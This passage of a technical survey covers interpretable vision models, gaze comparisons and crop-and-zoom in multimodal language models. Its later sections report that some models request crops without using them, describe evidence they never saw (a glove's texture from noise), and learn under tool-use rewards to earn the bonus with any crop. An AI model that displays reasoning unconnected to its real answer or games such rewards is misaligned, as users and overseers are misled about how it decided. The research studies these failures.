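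The user sees a highlighted patch of the new photograph next to the training patch it resembles, along with the number of points the resemblance added. The user learns more from this than from a glimpse, because "this wing looks like that junco's wing" is at least the beginning of a reason. On 200 species of bird, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same networks without prototypes, which supports Rudin's view that a model can be interpretable without being much less accurate.

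When a prototype model reports that one patch "looks like" another, it is measuring similarity between features inside the network, which may not match what people see. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that adding noise too faint to notice could make a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's belly, and that JPEG compression could change the similarity between patches that look alike to a person. The second result is more worrying in practice because compression is common, while the first requires a deliberate attack.

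Even when the match looks right, the user doesn't know whether the two wings are similar in colour, shape or texture. Because ProtoPNet processes the whole photograph before it compares patches, a highlighted cell can also contain information from outside its borders, as in the model of Malinowski and colleagues. ProtoPNet therefore gives a partial reason along with the region, but it can't guarantee, as a model that withholds pixels can, that the rest of the photograph had no effect on the decision.

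### Models that ask named questions

Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable by Design*, build the decision from questions that people can understand. Experts first write a list, with entries such as "Is the beak pale?" The model then asks one question at a time and chooses each by

next question = the q with the largest I(q(X); Y | answers so far)

where q(X) is the answer for image X, Y is the label and I is the expected information gain. This is the rule that Rangrej and Clark use to choose regions, applied to questions. The model stops when further answers would tell it little more about the label.

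The label depends only on the resulting record, which is a short list of questions and answers. The record shows which feature counted, so a user knows that the beak mattered for its colour and not its shape. It can also include an absence or a relation, but only if someone has put a question such as "Is there a chest tube?" or "Is the heart more than half as wide as the chest?" on the list.

The main drawback is that people have to write that list of questions and usually label thousands of training images with the answers. The model also can't use any evidence that the questions don't cover, which can lower accuracy on tasks where experts can't put everything they notice into words.

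A person or a model also has to answer the questions for each new image. If a deep network does this, it could output "pale beak" because of the snow in the background, and the user would again not see the reason for that answer. But a wrong answer about a beak is much easier to catch than a wrong reason inside a classifier, because the user can look at the beak.

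## Tests of whether the selected regions matter and match human gaze

A list of the regions a model selects is more useful if those regions matter to its decision, though it still doesn't give the reasons for the decision. Researchers use three kinds of test to check whether the regions matter, and each shows something different.

- The keep test gives a classifier only the selected area. High accuracy proves that the area contains enough information for that classifier to find the label.
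- The removal test blanks out the selected area and gives a network the rest. A sharp fall in accuracy suggests that the network needs something in that area and can't replace it from elsewhere.
- The gaze test compares the selected locations with the places where people look. A close match proves that the model and the people picked similar places.

The keep and removal tests can give different results. If either the beak or the wing is enough to identify a junco, the wing passes the keep test, but removing it doesn't change the prediction because the beak is still visible.

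For models that rank every pixel instead of selecting a few regions, the removal test is the gradual deletion test used on heatmaps. *CAMAL* (2026) pairs it with an insertion test, which starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in order of importance. If a hard-attention model's classifier receives only its glimpses, the model's ordinary accuracy is the result of the keep test, and researchers only need to compare it with the accuracy from other ways of choosing glimpses.

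### Keeping and removing Saccader's patches

Elsayed and colleagues compared Saccader's selector with simpler rules. One picked patches at random, and another picked those with the highest class scores. Two more picked the patches with the strongest edges, using a Sobel filter, which responds to sudden changes in brightness.

Six overlapping patches show much less of a photograph than six scattered ones, so comparing methods by number of glimpses is unfair. The researchers therefore also plotted accuracy against the area covered. Saccader was the most accurate for a given area, so its advantage didn't come only from covering more of the picture. The edge rules did poorly, which suggests that a patch full of detail isn't necessarily useful.

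For the removal test, they set the pixels in the chosen patches to zero and gave the resulting images to ResNet-v2-50, an ordinary network trained separately. Its accuracy fell further when they removed Saccader's patches than patches chosen by the other rules.

The patches therefore matter for the task, not only for Saccader. ResNet-v2-50 could not use a code shared only by Saccader's selector and classifier, so testing the patches on this separate network helps rule out such a code as the explanation. But the test doesn't show what Saccader's classifier uses in each patch. ResNet-v2-50 might need a patch because it shows a dog's ears, while Saccader's classifier responds to the collar in the same patch.

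Some of the fall may come from the black squares themselves, which ordinary photographs don't contain. Comparing several selection rules reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because overlapping patches leave one large hole and scattered patches leave many small ones.

### Replacing the glimpses in EVA

To test whether a model depends on the regions it selects, researchers can keep its classifier and change where it looks. Pan and colleagues did this with EVA, a descendant of RAM that they built to study how accuracy relates to human-like gaze.

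EVA takes 12 glimpses of each 32 × 32 pixel image in CIFAR-10. Each glimpse has a sharp 8 × 8 crop, which a convolutional network (CNN) processes, and a coarser view of the surrounding 16 × 16 pixels. One recurrent state determines the next location and another accumulates evidence for the label. A gate between them controls how much each new glimpse changes the second state.

EVA also adjusts how widely it explores. It draws each location from a bell curve with a width of

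σₜ = σ_min + (σ_max − σ_min) × tanh(α uₜ)

where α is a constant and uₜ is the gap between a short-term and a long-term average of the model's prediction error. A sudden change in the error widens the curve, so the next glimpse can land further away. During training the error comes from the correct label. Afterwards the model has no label, so it uses the change in its own predictions from one glimpse to the next. At no point does EVA learn from human gaze.

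The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with each model's own glimpses and with replacements. Guessing would give 10%.

| Glimpse locations | RAM | DRAM | EVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 61.6% | 62.2% | 79.8% |
| The same locations in shuffled order | 61.3% | 61.9% | 71.3% |
| Random | 43.5% | 38.4% | 70.5% |
| Always the centre | 45.1% | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Always one corner | 12.8% | 11.6% | 19.6% |

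All three models did better with their own locations, so those locations affect their decisions. The effect is smaller for EVA, which lost 9.3 percentage points with random glimpses, than for RAM, which lost 18.1. Twelve sharp crops cover up to three quarters of such a small image, so even random ones include much of it.

Shuffling the glimpses hardly affected RAM and DRAM, so a user can learn almost nothing about these models' decisions from the order of their glimpses. EVA lost 8.5 points, and Pan and colleagues conclude that its order encodes a meaningful strategy. They may be right, but the classifier had trained only on sequences in EVA's usual order. It could do worse on an unfamiliar order even if the usual one had no particular merit.

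### Why staring at the centre looks human

Pan and colleagues then compared EVA's glimpses with Gaze-CIFAR-10, a set of eye movements recorded as people viewed enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures. They condensed each recording into 12 fixations to match EVA's 12 glimpses, and scored the similarity with four standard measures. Dynamic time warping (DTW) measures the distance between two paths after stretching them in time to fit, so lower is better. ScanMatch scores how well two sequences line up. NSS measures how strongly human fixations concentrate at the model's glimpse locations, and AUC measures how well those locations separate places people looked at from places they didn't.

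People mostly look at the middle of these pictures, where the object usually is, so a policy can score well against human gaze without using the picture at all. In a companion paper, Pan and colleagues scored a policy that fixates the centre 12 times in a row. It beat EVA on two of four measures, DTW (702 to 856, where lower is better) and NSS (1.145 to 0.481). EVA did better on ScanMatch (0.316 to 0.300) and AUC (0.692 to 0.652).

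Their remedy is the Gaze Consistency Score (GCS). It first rescales each measure M so that staring at a corner scores 0 and an exact copy of the human path scores 1. It then subtracts what staring at the centre would have earned:

GCS = ¼ Σ (M̃ − M̃_centre) + 0.1 × S

M̃ is the rescaled measure, and the sum runs over all four measures. S is a score, at most 1, for how closely the model's movements resemble a person's in features such as total path length.

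EVA scored 0.064, and EVA-Mobile, a version built on a pretrained MobileNet, scored 0.080. Based on the reference values in the companion paper, an exact copy of the human path would score about 0.75. On the same basis, EVA's four corrected measures average about −0.02, so its positive score comes from the movement bonus. EVA-Mobile's average is barely above zero. These estimates are rough because the reference values don't reproduce every score in the EVA paper.

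A model also can't realistically be expected to match a person's gaze path exactly, since two people looking at the same picture take different paths. The model's score would be easier to interpret alongside a score comparing one person with another.

### Whether accuracy makes looking less human

Pan and colleagues argue that changes which improve a hard-attention model's accuracy tend to make its scanpaths less human-like, an effect they call an "alignment tax". Their CIFAR-10 results can be used to check this claim. EVA extends MRAM, and the CNN-only variant omits EVA's gate and its control of exploration.

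| Model | Accuracy | GCS |
|---|---|---|
| EVA | 79.77% | 0.064 |
| Saccader | 77.80% | −0.001 |
| EVA-Mobile | 76.14% | 0.080 |
| EVA, CNN only | 69.99% | −0.023 |
| EVA without the CNN | 62.41% | 0.057 |
| MRAM with coarse surroundings | 58.24% | 0.057 |

Two comparisons fit the claim. EVA-Mobile is 3.6 points less accurate than EVA, but its gaze score is slightly higher. The CNN-only variant is far more accurate than MRAM, but its gaze score is 0.080 lower.

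The rest of the table fits a general trade-off between accuracy and gaze match less well. EVA beats both Saccader and its own CNN-only variant on both measures. With the gate and the exploration control in place, adding the CNN raised accuracy by 17 points and also raised the gaze score slightly. Across all 16 hard-attention models and variants in the paper, the correlation between accuracy and GCS works out at about 0.13, whereas a general trade-off should make it clearly negative.

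So a strong feature extractor can make a model's gaze less human-like, perhaps because the model no longer needs to look around much, but this doesn't happen in every accurate model. Even this conclusion is tentative, because Pan and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, and the difference of 0.016 between EVA and EVA-Mobile could easily be chance. Saccader's score should also be treated with caution, because its "scanpath" is just its patches ordered by score.

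The companion paper also suggests that accuracy and similarity to human gaze are loosely linked. Its most accurate setting reached 65.31% with a GCS of 0.006, while its most human-like setting reached 58.50% with a GCS of 0.029. Over 12 glimpses, the most human-like setting moved its gaze a total of 190 pixels, compared with 430 for people.

The resemblance to human gaze is weaker on larger photographs. Pan and colleagues compared EVA-Mobile with people searching for a named object in COCO-Search18, a set of everyday scenes. EVA-Mobile's NSS was 0.307, a little below Saccader's 0.361, while Gazeformer, a model trained on human gaze, reached 1.961. EVA-Mobile was trained to classify images rather than search them, so this was a hard test for it.

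### Finding pneumonia from labels alone

When the correct region of an image is known, researchers can test whether a model selects it, which is more useful than testing whether the model selects the regions people look at. Wang and colleagues trained AdaptiveNN on 85% of about 30,000 chest X-rays, using only labels for whether pneumonia was present, and kept the rest for validation. Eighteen radiologists from 16 institutions had drawn boxes around the cloudy areas that indicate the disease, but the model never received these boxes.

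AdaptiveNN detected pneumonia better than a conventional model. Wang and colleagues report that its fixations closely match the radiologists' boxes, and they illustrate this with example X-rays. The average overlap across all the validation images would be stronger evidence, especially if compared with the overlap from always looking at the middle of each lung. Pneumonia tends to appear in some parts of the chest more than others, so looking at the same places every time might hit many of the boxes, just as always looking at the centre does well on CIFAR-10.

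If the match holds up, it suggests that the selector learned to find diseased tissue without being shown where it was. It doesn't establish how the classifier used that tissue. AdaptiveNN also received a low-resolution view of the whole X-ray, which could have contributed to the diagnosis.

### AdaptiveNN compared with people

For a more general comparison, Wang and colleagues used SALICON, a set of photographs marked with where about 60 online participants looked. The participants had five seconds per image and no instructions about where to look. AdaptiveNN, trained on ImageNet, chose three regions per photograph. The researchers measured the share p of all the participants' viewing points that fell inside those regions, and converted it to a score:

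score = (p_model − p_random) / (p_person − p_random)

Random regions score 0, and regions centred on one participant's viewing points score 1 on average. AdaptiveNN scored 1.09 on one part of the collection and 1.11 on the other. Locations drawn from a fixed bell curve scored 0.15 and 0.17, so a tendency to select regions near one spot doesn't explain AdaptiveNN's scores.

AdaptiveNN can score above 1 without having more humanlike gaze than a real person, because one participant's three regions reflect personal interests and may overlap, while a model that finds the places most people look will match more of the group's gaze. This comparison is still more informative than EVA's, because it includes the score a real person would get.

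The researchers also asked ten volunteers to rate how hard it was to classify images from six ImageNet categories. They compared the ratings with AdaptiveNN's estimate of how much it would gain from further glimpses. The correlation with the average rating ranged from 0.54 for snowploughs to 0.81 for monarch butterflies. Correlations with individual volunteers' ratings varied more, from 0.12 to 0.87.

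Finally, 39 judges tried to distinguish the model's behaviour from people's. Each completed 216 trials, half about fixations and half about difficulty ratings. In each trial, they chose which of two groups of three images showed a machine's behaviour, but in some trials the "machine" was another human sample or random behaviour.

| What the judges compared with human behaviour | Correct on fixations | Correct on difficulty |
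|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveNN | 51.2% | 49.9% |
| Another human sample | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| Random behaviour | 79.8% | 82.3% |

The judges couldn't distinguish AdaptiveNN from people, though they usually spotted random behaviour. But Wang and colleagues created the "human" fixations by sampling three regions from the combined map of all the participants, so they don't show any one person's path. The result shows that AdaptiveNN picks places that a crowd might pick, but not whether it moves between them as a person would.

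### Whether human-like gaze makes a model interpretable

A scanpath that resembles human gaze is easier to read. If a model attends to a bird's beak and then its wing, a user can follow the sequence and quickly notice when the model misses something. A sequence of glimpses at odd patches of bark is harder to follow.

A selected region's match with human gaze is also weak evidence that the region matters to the model. *GLIMPSE* (2025) ran removal and insertion tests on models that handle both images and text. Maps of human attention did better than the models' own raw attention weights in every comparison. In one, the removal score was 0.589 for the human maps and 0.723 for the raw weights, where lower is better. The human maps contain no information about the models, so they presumably did well because people look at the informative parts of a picture.

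A match with human gaze is not evidence of how a model reached a particular decision. Two of the models in the EVA paper's comparison, DeepGaze IIE and Gazeformer, only predict where people will look and don't classify images. Gazeformer nevertheless has a GCS of 0.068, higher than EVA's 0.064. Since a model can earn this score without making any decision, GCS measures plausibility, not how well a model's decisions are explained. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, whose attention can look sensible without being faithful, and argues that only intervening on a model can establish what causes its output.

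A model may also look where people look, but for different reasons. Wang and colleagues note that AdaptiveNN often fixates on faces, hands and things people use, such as food and tennis rackets. People may look at a hand because they are interested in what someone is doing, whereas a model trained on ImageNet may look at it because hands help predict the label, as they did when BagNet recognised the tench by the fingers holding it. The model's fixation would then match human gaze even though it was part of a shortcut.

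Places that help a model can also differ from places that attract people. When Wang and colleagues used GradCAM to choose AdaptiveNN's single fixation on ImageNet, accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 74.1% for the fixed bell curve and 73.5% for random locations. On SALICON, GradCAM's regions were no more human-like than random ones, scoring −0.09, while the bell curve scored 0.15. The two tests used different photographs, and GradCAM's regions may have scored badly partly because they overlap, so this evidence is only suggestive.

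Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, go further and treat eye-tracking data as ground truth for saliency maps from three families of networks, on birds, chest X-rays and faces. A poor match then counts against the map. But if a network relies on the background, a faithful map should match human gaze poorly. *GLIMPSE* likewise warns that scoring explanations this way can penalise them for showing valid cues that people overlook.

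The choice of measure can also determine whether a network appears to match human gaze. Stefani and colleagues found that the Vision Mamba network's maps covered almost the same area as human gaze, but their correlation with it was close to zero. Reporting only the overlap would suggest a close match.

Training a model to imitate human gaze would make its resemblance to human gaze even less informative, because its glimpses would look reasonable even if its decisions were not. A glimpse of a metal token in the corner of an X-ray might have exposed a shortcut, but the trained model could stop looking there and still use the token through a wider view of the image. EVA and AdaptiveNN learn only from labels, so their departures from human gaze are still informative, and an auditor could start with those. A glimpse where no person would look may reflect a shortcut or a good cue that people miss.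 Changing that part of the image is a better test of which it is than comparing more scanpaths.

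## Crop-and-zoom in multimodal language models

Most people who encounter selected glimpses today probably do so in a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text. When a question concerns a small detail, the model can get an enlarged view of part of the image while it reasons, before answering. This is called crop-and-zoom, and it is the main form of what researchers call "thinking with images". In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) write that mixing images into the written reasoning gives a model "a more transparent and relatable cognitive process", though their tests cast doubt on this for current models.

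### One run, step by step

V* Bench, a common test for these models, has 191 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs. One question is whether a glove is rubber, cotton, Kevlar or leather.

1. The model receives the whole photograph, the question and a description of the crop tool. It turns the photograph into image tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent a small area, and processes them together with the words.
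2. It writes some reasoning, for example that the glove looks like rubber but is too small to be sure. It then writes a tool call. In the version that Liu and colleagues used, the call gives two opposite corners of a rectangle and the number of the image to crop, with 1 for the original.
3. A separate program cuts out the rectangle, enlarges it and adds it to the conversation as a new image.
4. The model continues from everything in the conversation so far. It either requests another crop or gives its answer.

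The same network therefore acts as both selector and classifier, and the crops it requested form the glimpse record.

### The full image stays available

Strict hard attention guarantees that the withheld parts of an image never reach the classifier. Crop-and-zoom gives no such guarantee, because the whole original photograph stays in the conversation until the end. Repainting the background could therefore change the answer even if every crop stayed the same. AdaptiveNN's glance causes a similar problem, but the glance is a small, blurred copy, whereas multimodal language models often receive the photograph in considerable detail. Cropping only gives the model more tokens for part of a photograph it already has.

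In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026; a different group from the developers of AdaptiveNN) distinguish three ways a model can get from a photograph and a question to an answer. It can answer directly from the full photograph. It can answer from what a crop shows, which is what a user who sees the crop will assume. Or the act of calling the crop tool can influence the answer, whatever the crop shows. For example, a model that has just written that it will zoom in to confirm the glove is rubber may become more confident in "rubber" even if the crop shows a wall.

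### Whether the crops show the right thing

A crop can't support an answer if it misses the object the question asks about. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how often DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two open models that learned to crop through reinforcement learning, produced relevant crops. They gave GPT-4o the question and each crop, and asked whether the crop clearly showed anything the question mentioned. Even though one such crop was enough for a run to pass, only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's on V* Bench came with a relevant crop.

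Liu and colleagues applied a form of the keep test, giving GPT-4o only the crops and their coordinates and asking it to answer the question. With DeepEyes's crops, GPT-4o correctly answered 85.4% of the questions about an object's attributes, such as its colour or material, but only 19.4% of those about the relative positions of two objects. DeepEyes itself answered 86.8% of the position questions correctly. Its crops covered only 0.7% of the photograph on average, so they often left out at least one of the two objects. DeepEyes must have got much of the information for those answers from the full photograph.

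These judgments are rough. On HR-Bench 8K, a set of even larger images, Hou and colleagues found that DeepEyes gave a correct answer with a relevant crop for only 6.7% of the questions. Liu and colleagues, using different instructions, found that GPT-4o could answer 25.8% of the questions from the crops alone. The two figures differ, but both are far below DeepEyes's accuracy of about 70%.

### Replacing the crops with noise

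Liu and colleagues also tested whether the crops affect the answer. They altered each model's finished reasoning and had the model answer again. In one version, they replaced the crops with random noise and left the text alone. In the other, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the text, for example by changing an object's colour to one of the wrong options.

Replacing DeepEyes's crops with noise lowered its accuracy on V* Bench from 89.00% to 88.48%, a net loss of one question out of 191. Corrupting the text lowered it to 75.92%. Pixel-Reasoner's accuracy rose from 87.43% to 87.98% with noise and fell to 79.23% with corrupted text. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models make little use of the visual evidence.

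This probably goes too far, because the text that a model writes after receiving a crop can already describe what the crop showed. If the model has seen in the crop that the glove has the smooth surface of rubber and has written this down, it can answer "rubber" without the crop. Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for not reusing the original text in their own tests. The inserted mistakes also pointed to a particular wrong option, while noise doesn't favour any option. The experiment does show that the models hardly use the crops when they answer, but the crops may have had an effect earlier.

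### Replacing the crops during the run

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing each crop as soon as the model requested it, so the model wrote all the later text in response to the replacement. They tested six open models on five benchmarks and intervened at three levels.

- For the whole method, they compared each model's accuracy with the crop tool and without it.
- For a whole run, they replaced every crop with one of the same shape from a random place in the same photograph.
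- For a single step, they replaced one crop and measured how the model's preference among the answers changed.

Access to the tool often made little difference. Across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, the effect ranged from a loss of 3.7 percentage points to a gain of 21.3. The table shows the results on V* Bench. The baseline for DeepEyes is lower there than in the tests of Liu and colleagues because the two groups ran the model differently.

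| Model | Accuracy without the tool | With real crops | With random crops | Change from real to random | Calls per question, real and random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | +0.5 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | −1.0 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | −2.1 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | −48.2 | 1.1 and 6.5 |
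| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | −60.7 | 1.1 and 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | −64.2 | 2.1 and 9.1 |

DeepEyes requested about one crop per question, and the crop's content made no difference. When Wang and colleagues returned pure noise instead of a crop of a glove, DeepEyes wrote that the glove had "a smooth, pliable texture" and answered "rubber".

Another explanation for Thyme's small change is that the model, which crops by writing short Python programs, did so for only about one question in ten, so there were few crops to replace. Its three-point gain from the tool probably has little to do with the crops, since two of the three points remained when the crops were random. Wang and colleagues also gave the models different general instructions when they removed the tool, which could account for some of the gain.

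*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) describes behaviour like that of DeepEyes in models that don't crop. These models often write that they will check the figure again. When the researchers swapped the image for a similar one partway through the reasoning, the models failed to detect the swap, and accuracy fell by up to 60%.

### Why the largest drops are inflated

Mini-o3 and the two Qwen models often detected that a random crop didn't show what they had requested. In the glove example, Mini-o3 wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove and would try a different box. The next crop was random too, so the model tried again, and 84.8% of its runs reached the limit of 12 calls. A run that reached the limit without an answer counted as wrong, even if the model could have answered from the full photograph.

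Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test, but when a model reached the limit, they told it that it had no calls left and had to answer immediately. Accuracy rose from 30.4% to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 38.2% to 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 23.6% to 36.6% for Mini-o3. Missing answers account for about 70% of the drop for Qwen3-VL-8B but only about 20% for Mini-o3.

All three models still did much worse than with real crops, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that useful evidence was lost. Lost evidence can be only part of the reason, because the models also did worse than with no tool. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.2% without the tool, 11 points more than with random crops and a forced answer. A series of irrelevant crops seems to confuse the model as well as deprive it of detail. The large drops show that crops can affect these models' answers, but they overstate how much the real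 crops help.

### Visual evidence gain

The single-step test measures how much one crop helped, with no repeated calls to distort the result. Wang and colleagues stop a run at a chosen point, add the marker that opens the final answer and read the probability that the model gives to each option. They then compute the gap

g = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)

which is 1 if the model is certain of the right answer and −1 if it is certain of a wrong one. They compute this gap before the call, after the real crop, and after a random crop of the same shape. The text and the call stay the same in the last two cases. The visual evidence gain of the crop is

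VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before) = g_real − g_random

They average it over three random crops.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives these probabilities for the glove.

| Point in the run | Rubber (correct) | Leather (most likely wrong option) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After the real crop | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| After a random crop | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

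The gap rose by 0.55 after the real crop, but it would have risen by 0.15 after an irrelevant one. The remaining 0.40 is the visual evidence gain, the part of the rise that depends on what the crop showed.

On V* Bench, DeepEyes's gap rose by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one, so its average visual evidence gain was only 0.053. Because about 87% of the improvement also occurred with a random crop, comparing the model's confidence before and after each call would greatly overstate how much the crop's content helped. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap rose by 0.200 after a real crop and 0.001 after a random one, so nearly all of the improvement depended on what the crop showed.

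Individual calls varied widely around that average. Qwen3-VL-8B made 64% of its calls when its gap was already above 0.95, which left almost no room for improvement. In the other calls, its visual evidence gain averaged 0.55. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, the average was −0.20, which means the real crop moved the model further from the right answer than a random one did.

Visual evidence gain is a tool for researchers. A user couldn't check it, because calculating it requires the model's internal probabilities and the correct answer, which the user is trying to find.

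### How many runs use their crops well

Wang and colleagues used these measurements to sort the runs of four models into groups. A run counts as "calling without looking" if the gap was above 0.95 before the first call, or if every crop had a visual evidence gain below 0.01. It counts as "looking without planning" if a crop helped but the model kept calling after it was confident, or reached the limit. The remaining runs with calls are "calibrated". The shares on V* Bench were as follows.

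| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% |

In about 58% of the runs in the "calling without looking" group, the model wrote its final answer before it requested a crop, compared with about 28% of calibrated runs. A user can check for this without special access if the product displays the model's reasoning.

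The name "calling without looking" doesn't fit every run in that group. Under the rule, only crops that moved the model towards the correct answer count, so the group also includes runs whose only crop strongly misled the model. Such runs are probably a small minority in Qwen3-VL-8B, which was right 91% of the time.

The same feature of the rule weakens Wang and colleagues' finding that calibrated runs account for most of the accuracy that models gain from the tool. In Qwen3-VL-8B, calibrated runs added 7.6 points, and the other groups together lowered the total gain slightly, to 6.9. But a run counts as calibrated only if it contains a crop that favoured the correct answer, so the definition itself concentrates some of the gains in this group. The share of runs in each group is more informative. In three of the four models, most runs include a crop that did little or nothing to help the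 model reach its answer.

### Where the improvement in accuracy comes from

Models that crop usually score higher than the models they were built from, but cropping may not be the reason. In *Your VLM May Not Be Thinking with Interleaved Images*, Yang, Zhu and Huang (2026) argue that the improvement comes mainly from the extra training, which makes the models better at generating text, and that the images added during reasoning play no significant part. They ask developers to test whether those images are necessary.

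Results from Hou and colleagues fit this argument. They trained one version of their model with rewards only for correct answers, and it drifted towards reasoning in text alone but still scored 82.7% on V* Bench. The original model scored 75.0%, and the finished model, which crops regularly, scored 84.8%, so most of the improvement didn't require regular cropping.

The full photograph can also provide enough detail by itself. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) describes a method that never crops. Partway through the network, it finds the image tokens that receive the most attention from the question's words. It keeps those tokens unchanged and averages the others in blocks, so the later layers have less background to process. Without further training, the method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on V* Bench from 79.1% to 89.0%. DeepEyes, the same model trained to crop, scored 84.3%.

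Yang and colleagues' argument seems right for DeepEyes, but it doesn't hold for every model. Qwen3-VL-8B did better with the crop tool than without it on four of the five benchmarks, and its visual evidence gain was high when the model wasn't already confident.

### Rewards that ignore what the crop shows

Liu, Hou and Wang and their colleagues all suspect that the cause is how developers reward these models during reinforcement learning. For each question, the model generates several runs, and each run receives a score. Training makes the runs that scored above the group's average more likely. The score usually depends on whether the answer is correct and the output has the right format, sometimes with a bonus for calling the tool. A run with a crop of the glove and a run with a crop of the wall score the same if both end in "rubber", so training does not favour the useful crop.

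Rewarding a model for using the crop tool can even make its crops worse. Liu and colleagues trained copies of the same model with different rewards and measured how often another model could answer V* Bench questions from the crops alone. It could answer 28.8% of the questions when training rewarded only the answer and the format, but only 7.9% under Pixel-Reasoner's reward scheme, which encourages cropping. Under that scheme, the trained model could earn the reward with any crop and then answer from the full photograph.

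Wang and colleagues call the reward explanation a hypothesis, because confirming it would require training runs that differ only in the reward. The comparison by Liu and colleagues comes close to this and is good evidence that rewards affect whether crops contain the right thing, but it doesn't establish whether rewards also determine how much the answer depends on the crops.

### Rewarding sufficient and small crops

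Liu and colleagues' remedy is to reward crops that are enough to answer the question and no larger than necessary. The total reward is

R = accuracy + format + 0.5 × s × m

where s is 1 if a separate model can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. m is the average size of the crops in the group of runs divided by their size in this run, up to a maximum of 2. A run whose crops are sufficient and half the average size therefore earns an extra 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1. Without m, the model learned to request the entire photograph twice, which always gives the separate model enough to work with.

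The training produced much better crops. On V* Bench, the crops were sufficient in 75.9% of runs, compared with 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner, and accuracy rose from 85.9% to 91.1%. But when Liu and colleagues repeated the noise test, replacing the crops lowered the new model's accuracy by only 3.1 points, or six questions, which could be chance (p = 0.07). Corrupting the text lowered accuracy by 17.8 points, so the final answer still depended mostly on the text.

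### Rewarding each tool call

Hou and colleagues' tool-aware policy optimization rewards each tool call separately. A judge model receives the question and the call's output, but not the reasoning of the model being trained, and checks whether the output contains useful evidence. The total reward is a weighted sum of the answer's score and the average score of the calls, with more weight on the answer. The model also loses points for obvious misuse, such as repeating a crop that changes nothing.

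The resulting model, CodeV, gave a correct answer with a relevant crop for 68.0% of V* Bench questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes, although both had an accuracy of 84.8%. On HR-Bench 8K, CodeV's share was only 13.3%, about twice that of DeepEyes. CodeV was trained on nearly the same criterion that Hou and colleagues used to evaluate it, so these figures may make it look better than it is.

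In a separate test, Hou and colleagues masked CodeV's crops, replaced them with noise or random crops, or removed them. The written reasoning changed in 79% to 90% of runs and the next tool call in 24% to 51%, but the final answer changed in only 8% to 10%. DeepEyes changed its final answer in about 5% of runs.

Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its crops. This is convincing for its reasoning but less so for its answers. When a crop was useless, CodeV often switched to another line of reasoning or answered directly, but it usually chose the same option.

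The original crop may still have had an effect. A removal test can miss the effect of evidence that is also available elsewhere, and crop-and-zoom always leaves a second copy in the original photograph.

### Training the model to answer "unknown"

DeFacto (Xu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) removes that second copy during training by covering the evidence in the photograph itself, and teaches the model not to answer when that evidence is missing. Each question comes with three versions of the image. The model only names the boxes that contain its evidence and doesn't receive enlarged crops, but the approach could also apply to models that crop.

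- In the original image, the model earns rewards for the correct answer and for boxes that overlap the evidence.
- With the evidence masked, it earns a reward for answering "unknown". It loses points for guessing, and more points if the guess is correct, because a correct answer without the evidence must come from a shortcut or luck.
- With irrelevant regions masked, it has to answer normally. Otherwise it could learn to answer "unknown" whenever it finds a masked patch.

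Xu and colleagues built about 100,000 training images in this way. A language model listed what each question depended on, and an object detector located it. They tested the model on about 1,500 questions for which people had marked the evidence. Their main measure, mean average precision, combines how well the boxes match with whether the answer is correct, on a scale up to 100. It rose from 0.7 for the original model to 29.3, and accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. (Another chart in the paper gives 35.5 for the finished model.) The original model had no training in marking evidence this way, so a fairer comparison is with a version whose reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers and the right format. That version scored 20.9, with 56.8% accuracy, so the rewards for well-placed boxes and for answering "unknown" together added 8.4 points of mean average precision and 4.0 percentage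 points of accuracy.

Penalising answers without evidence is the most direct of these remedies, because it makes the answer depend on a region of the photograph. But the answer need not depend on the boxes the model draws. The model could find the glove, answer correctly and still draw its box somewhere else, though the reward for overlap makes this less likely. The results also cover only the boxes and answers on ordinary images, not how often the model answers "unknown" when a new image lacks the evidence.

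Developers could restore the guarantee of strict hard attention by giving the final decision to a second model that receives only the question and the crops. The keep test of Liu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much accuracy this would lose. Using only the crops from their improved model, GPT-4o correctly answered 75.9% of the questions on V* Bench and 44.7% of those on HR-Bench 8K, while the improved model scored 91.1% and 72.2% with the full images. A second model trained for the task might do better. The first model would still choose the crops after processing the whole photograph, so leakage would remain possible.

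### Closed models

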